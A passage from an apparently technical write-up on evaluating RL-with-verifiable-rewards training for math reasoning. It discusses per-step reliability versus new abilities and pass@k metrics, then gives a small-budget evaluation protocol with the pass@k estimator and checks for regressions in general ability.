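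*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how more reliable steps can amount to a new ability. If a problem takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 70,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about once in 13. The model can now solve a problem that was practically impossible before, without having learned any new kind of step. This fits the results on the new arithmetic problems, where Qwen trained with correct rewards did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model.

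Research on the model's internals suggests that training makes the model more reliable. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes how likely the model is to produce particular outputs, but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. This is consistent with the 50-step example, because changing those probabilities can make every step more reliable.

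So the disagreement is partly about what counts as new. Accuracy on one attempt measures how often a user who asks once gets a correct answer. Pass@k matters when a program can pick out the correct answer from several attempts, as with code that comes with tests. In those cases, a narrower range of solutions is a loss. Neither measure shows how the model finds its answers. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends also reporting how many problems the base model solved but the trained model did not in the same number of attempts.

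A small budget can't resolve the dispute. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no consistent loss of variety, but they compared only up to ten attempts, and the base model often overtakes the trained one only at tens or hundreds. Their results do show DeepScaleR's lead on AIME 2024 shrinking from 9.0 points with one attempt to 0.2 with ten, as we would expect if training made the model use its existing abilities more reliably.

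### An evaluation protocol for a small budget

The plan below assumes one main recipe and a test set of 500 problems.

1. **Split the problems before training.** Keep 200 for choosing prompts and checkpoints and 500 for the final test. At least some of the 500 should be newer than the model or come from a generator.
2. **Find the best baseline.** Try the untrained model with and without its chat template, with worked examples, and at two or three temperatures. Use the 200 validation problems for this, and give the trained model the same search.
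3. **Train three seeds and one random-reward control.** Choose checkpoints on the validation problems only. If there is money for just one seed, report the gain as a single result.
4. **Test all five models once under identical conditions.** Use the same GPU, software versions, token limit and parser, with four answers per problem. Report strict and lenient accuracy, the share of truncated answers, and the paired difference from the baseline with its interval.
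5. **Count gains and losses separately.** On 100 of the problems, sample 16 answers from the untrained model and from one trained model, and list the problems that only one of them solves.

The final test takes 10,000 answers, about half as many as a training run of 300 steps with 64 answers each. The 16-answer comparison adds up to 3,200. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers to a problem are correct, the standard estimate of pass@k is

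$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

If two of 16 sampled answers are correct, for example, pass@4 is 45%. This figure averages over all possible sets of four answers, which makes better use of the samples than looking only at the first four.

A model that improved at mathematics may have become worse at something else. *GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B* infers from a small KL divergence that the model kept its general abilities, but TRL measures KL on answers to the training problems. A low value on those answers doesn't rule out larger changes on other prompts, so testing those abilities directly is safer.

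A few hundred general-knowledge questions and a few hundred instructions with checkable constraints are enough to catch a serious decline. If the model is also meant to write code, it needs a programming test. With LoRA, switching off the adapter restores the exact starting model, so the same program can test both versions. Someone should also read the answers to twenty ordinary requests, such as rewriting an email, to see whether the model now adds unwanted boxed answers or reasoning tags.
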